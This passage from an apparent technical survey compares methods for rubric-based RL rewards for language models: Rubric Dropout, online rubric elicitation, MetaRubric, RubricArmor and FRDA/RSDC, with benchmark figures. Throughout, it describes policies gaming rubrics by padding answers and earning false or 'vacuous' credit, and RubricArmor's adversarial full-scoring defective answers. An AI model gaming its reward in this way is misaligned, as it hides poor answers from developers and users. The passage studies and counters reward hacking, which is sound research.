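Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In medicine, a developer who stopped training at the best moment would have done almost as well without dropout, but would have needed something like the stronger grader to recognize that moment. The benefit was less consistent in smaller models. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the items made no difference to the medical score late in training, though dropping 30% raised it by 1.7 points.

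Similar items can weaken the effect. If two items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops them together, which improved the scores further.

Rubric Dropout adds no judgment to the reward, so it is the clearest exception to the suspicion that repairs bring back overall judgment. But Claude graded the answers item by item, so these results mainly show that dropout reduces false credit. They don't show whether the answers got better or worse in ways that no item covers.

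### Writing new items during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds to the rubric as the policy changes. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted items, removes duplicates, and adds about eight items to the rubric before the policy is updated.

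In one of their examples, a question about testing for carbon dioxide, the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that doesn't. Comparing the two answers could produce a rubric item about the irrelevant fact, which nobody would have thought to write beforehand.

Deciding whether a difference between two answers makes one better takes overall judgment, even though finding the difference does not. o3-mini's instructions are to focus on criteria that separate "genuinely helpful" answers from those that game the system. The new items therefore depend on which answers o3-mini classifies as helpful, and the grader then applies them as if they were part of the original rubric.

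Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding items. They prove that the difference between the training update under the true reward and the update under the rubric is at most

c × (total weight of the missing items)

where c depends on the policy. Adding a missing item with the right weight therefore lowers this limit. The proof assumes that true quality is itself a weighted sum of items. In the example of the confused father, that holds only if some of the items are conditional.

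They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics written by people, including experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, and reported gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Ryu and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried the method on RubricHub's medical prompts. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model was 10.6%, far below FORK's, and its answers still averaged 8,736 characters. The two studies used different rubrics and measures, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that new items alone may not stop a policy from padding its answers.

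### Revising items and checking the evidence

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) start from a problem they call *vacuous credit*, in which a grader gives an answer credit for an item even though the required content is missing. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. One item requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines vary by region, but the grader still gives it credit for the item.

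To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for an item and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Removing the required content made surprisingly little difference, although nobody seems to have checked by hand that the deletions were complete.

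MetaRubric asks the grader for three scores on each item: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts. The weighted item score T, between 0 and 1, then goes into a second formula:

rubric reward = min(T, S) × (1 + Q) / 2

S measures how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and Q is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. If T is 0.8, S is 0.9 and Q is 0.5, the reward is 0.6. S and Q are both overall judgments, so MetaRubric openly brings that kind of judgment back.

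Another part of the reward avoids such judgments. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's reply, and the reward rises with the number it gets right. A language model wrote the questions, but scoring the small model's answers requires only a key.

At the end of each training stage, MetaRubric gives more weight to the groups of items that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep optional items from outweighing essential ones. It also rewrites ambiguous items, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if the grader's verdicts move closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed. In the HealthBench run with Qwen3-4B, the wording or classification of 45.2% of the items changed at least once, although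 physicians had written the original rubrics.

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO, but other algorithms did about as well. On HealthBench-Hard's accuracy items, Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 when trained by GRPO with a fixed rubric and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, scored 13.3 with no changes to the rubric. PubMedQA is a more independent test because experts labelled each answer as yes, no or maybe. On that test, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, but it beat the best alternative algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8. Each configuration was trained only once.

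The revised rubric also wasn't much use by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final version, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 10.6 for GRPO with a fixed rubric. They suggest that the revisions helped by addressing the errors the policy was making at the time. If so, a revision can improve the reward for one stage of training without describing what physicians want any more accurately.

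### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find a rubric's gaps before a policy can exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every item. If the grader gives it full marks, a second model checks whether the answer has a real defect that makes it substantially worse. A third model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a fourth reviews the change. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

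In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. But RubricArmor closes only the gaps its attacker finds, so another answer could still give the wrong population and get full marks.

The second model makes an overall judgment, because it has to decide how much a defect matters to the whole answer. The experiments suggest that this step helps. On nine sets of paired answers, scores from ordinary generated rubrics favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, and RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%. The average was 71.7% when a model only described possible defects without writing an answer that contained them. It was 72.8% when the attacker wrote full-scoring answers without deliberate defects and no model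 checked their quality.

The rubrics hardly got longer. On one group of tests, the average went from 4.36 items to 4.66, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better items.

RubricArmor's rubrics also produced better policies than other rubrics in most tests judged by GPT-4.1. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B had a length-corrected win rate of 24.3% after training with RubricArmor, 22.8% with the best competing rubrics and 18.2% with ordinary generated ones. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-4B, which scored 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with ordinary rubrics. All the training prompts were everyday requests, so it is unclear how well the method would work in medicine. A physician could do the second model's job there, and would have to read only the bad answers that had already received full marks.

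### Balancing the types of item

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) examines how the scores within a rubric's total change during training. GPT-5.4 sorted the rubric items for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total kept rising, but communication style stopped improving, and scores on items about conciseness fell. The policy was trading points on a small part of the rubric for larger gains elsewhere.

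They also subtracted from each dimension's score what a linear formula could predict from the other scores. The remainders for factual reliability and communication style declined. Factual reliability therefore declined relative to what the other scores would predict, but it may not have gotten worse. The falling scores for conciseness are easier to interpret.

Their first remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), compares answers separately on each dimension. It standardizes each dimension's scores within the group, as GRPO does with the total, and gives every dimension equal weight. Suppose a rubric has 90 points for medical content and 10 for communication. One answer earns 80 points for content and none for communication, while another earns 60 and 10. Under a weighted sum, the first wins by 80 to 70. Under FRDA, in a group with only these two answers, they tie because each is ahead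 on one dimension.

FRDA doesn't ask for an overall judgment of any answer, so it is another exception to the suspicion about repairs. But it replaces the physician's weights with a judgment that every dimension matters equally. A physician who gave 90 points to medical content presumably didn't want communication to count as much. Someone also has to choose the dimensions.

Xia and colleagues' second remedy, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), is meant to recover dimensions that the rubric lacks. It adds the score from Skywork, a reward model trained on people's overall preferences, after removing the part that the rubric's dimensions can predict. Pan and colleagues also used overall preferences, but only to infer weights for existing criteria, whereas RSDC can use them to add something that no rubric item covers.

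The table compares these methods with Rubric Dropout, using Qwen3-4B on Arena-Hard. The scores are averages from late in training.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sum of items | 67.4 |
| Plain average of the dimension scores | 64.8 |
| Rubric Dropout, half the items dropped | 69.5 |
| FRDA | 72.5 |
| Preference model alone, no rubric | 77.1 |
| Weighted sum plus preference model | 78.1 |
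| RSDC | 79.6 |

The plain average also gave the dimensions equal weight but did worse than no repair, so FRDA's advantage depends on standardizing each dimension first. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, FRDA scored 49.7%, compared with 40.7% for the weighted sum and 45.0% for Rubric Dropout. On HealthBench, FRDA and Rubric Dropout scored about the same (55.7 and 55.5), possibly because the medical rubrics were already better balanced.

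The preference model results give the strongest support for the suspicion about repairs. Used alone, the model beat the weighted sum by 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, and adding the rubric through RSDC gained only another 2.5. Most of the gain therefore came from overall judgment. But Arena-Hard also compares whole answers, which favours the preference model. The signal left after removing the rubric's part may also include the model's biases, such as a bias towards certain formatting, as well as qualities the rubric missed.

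Xia and colleagues tested RSDC only on chat because they had no ready-made preference model for medicine or science. To use it for medical advice, a developer would probably first have to collect many physicians' overall comparisons of answers.
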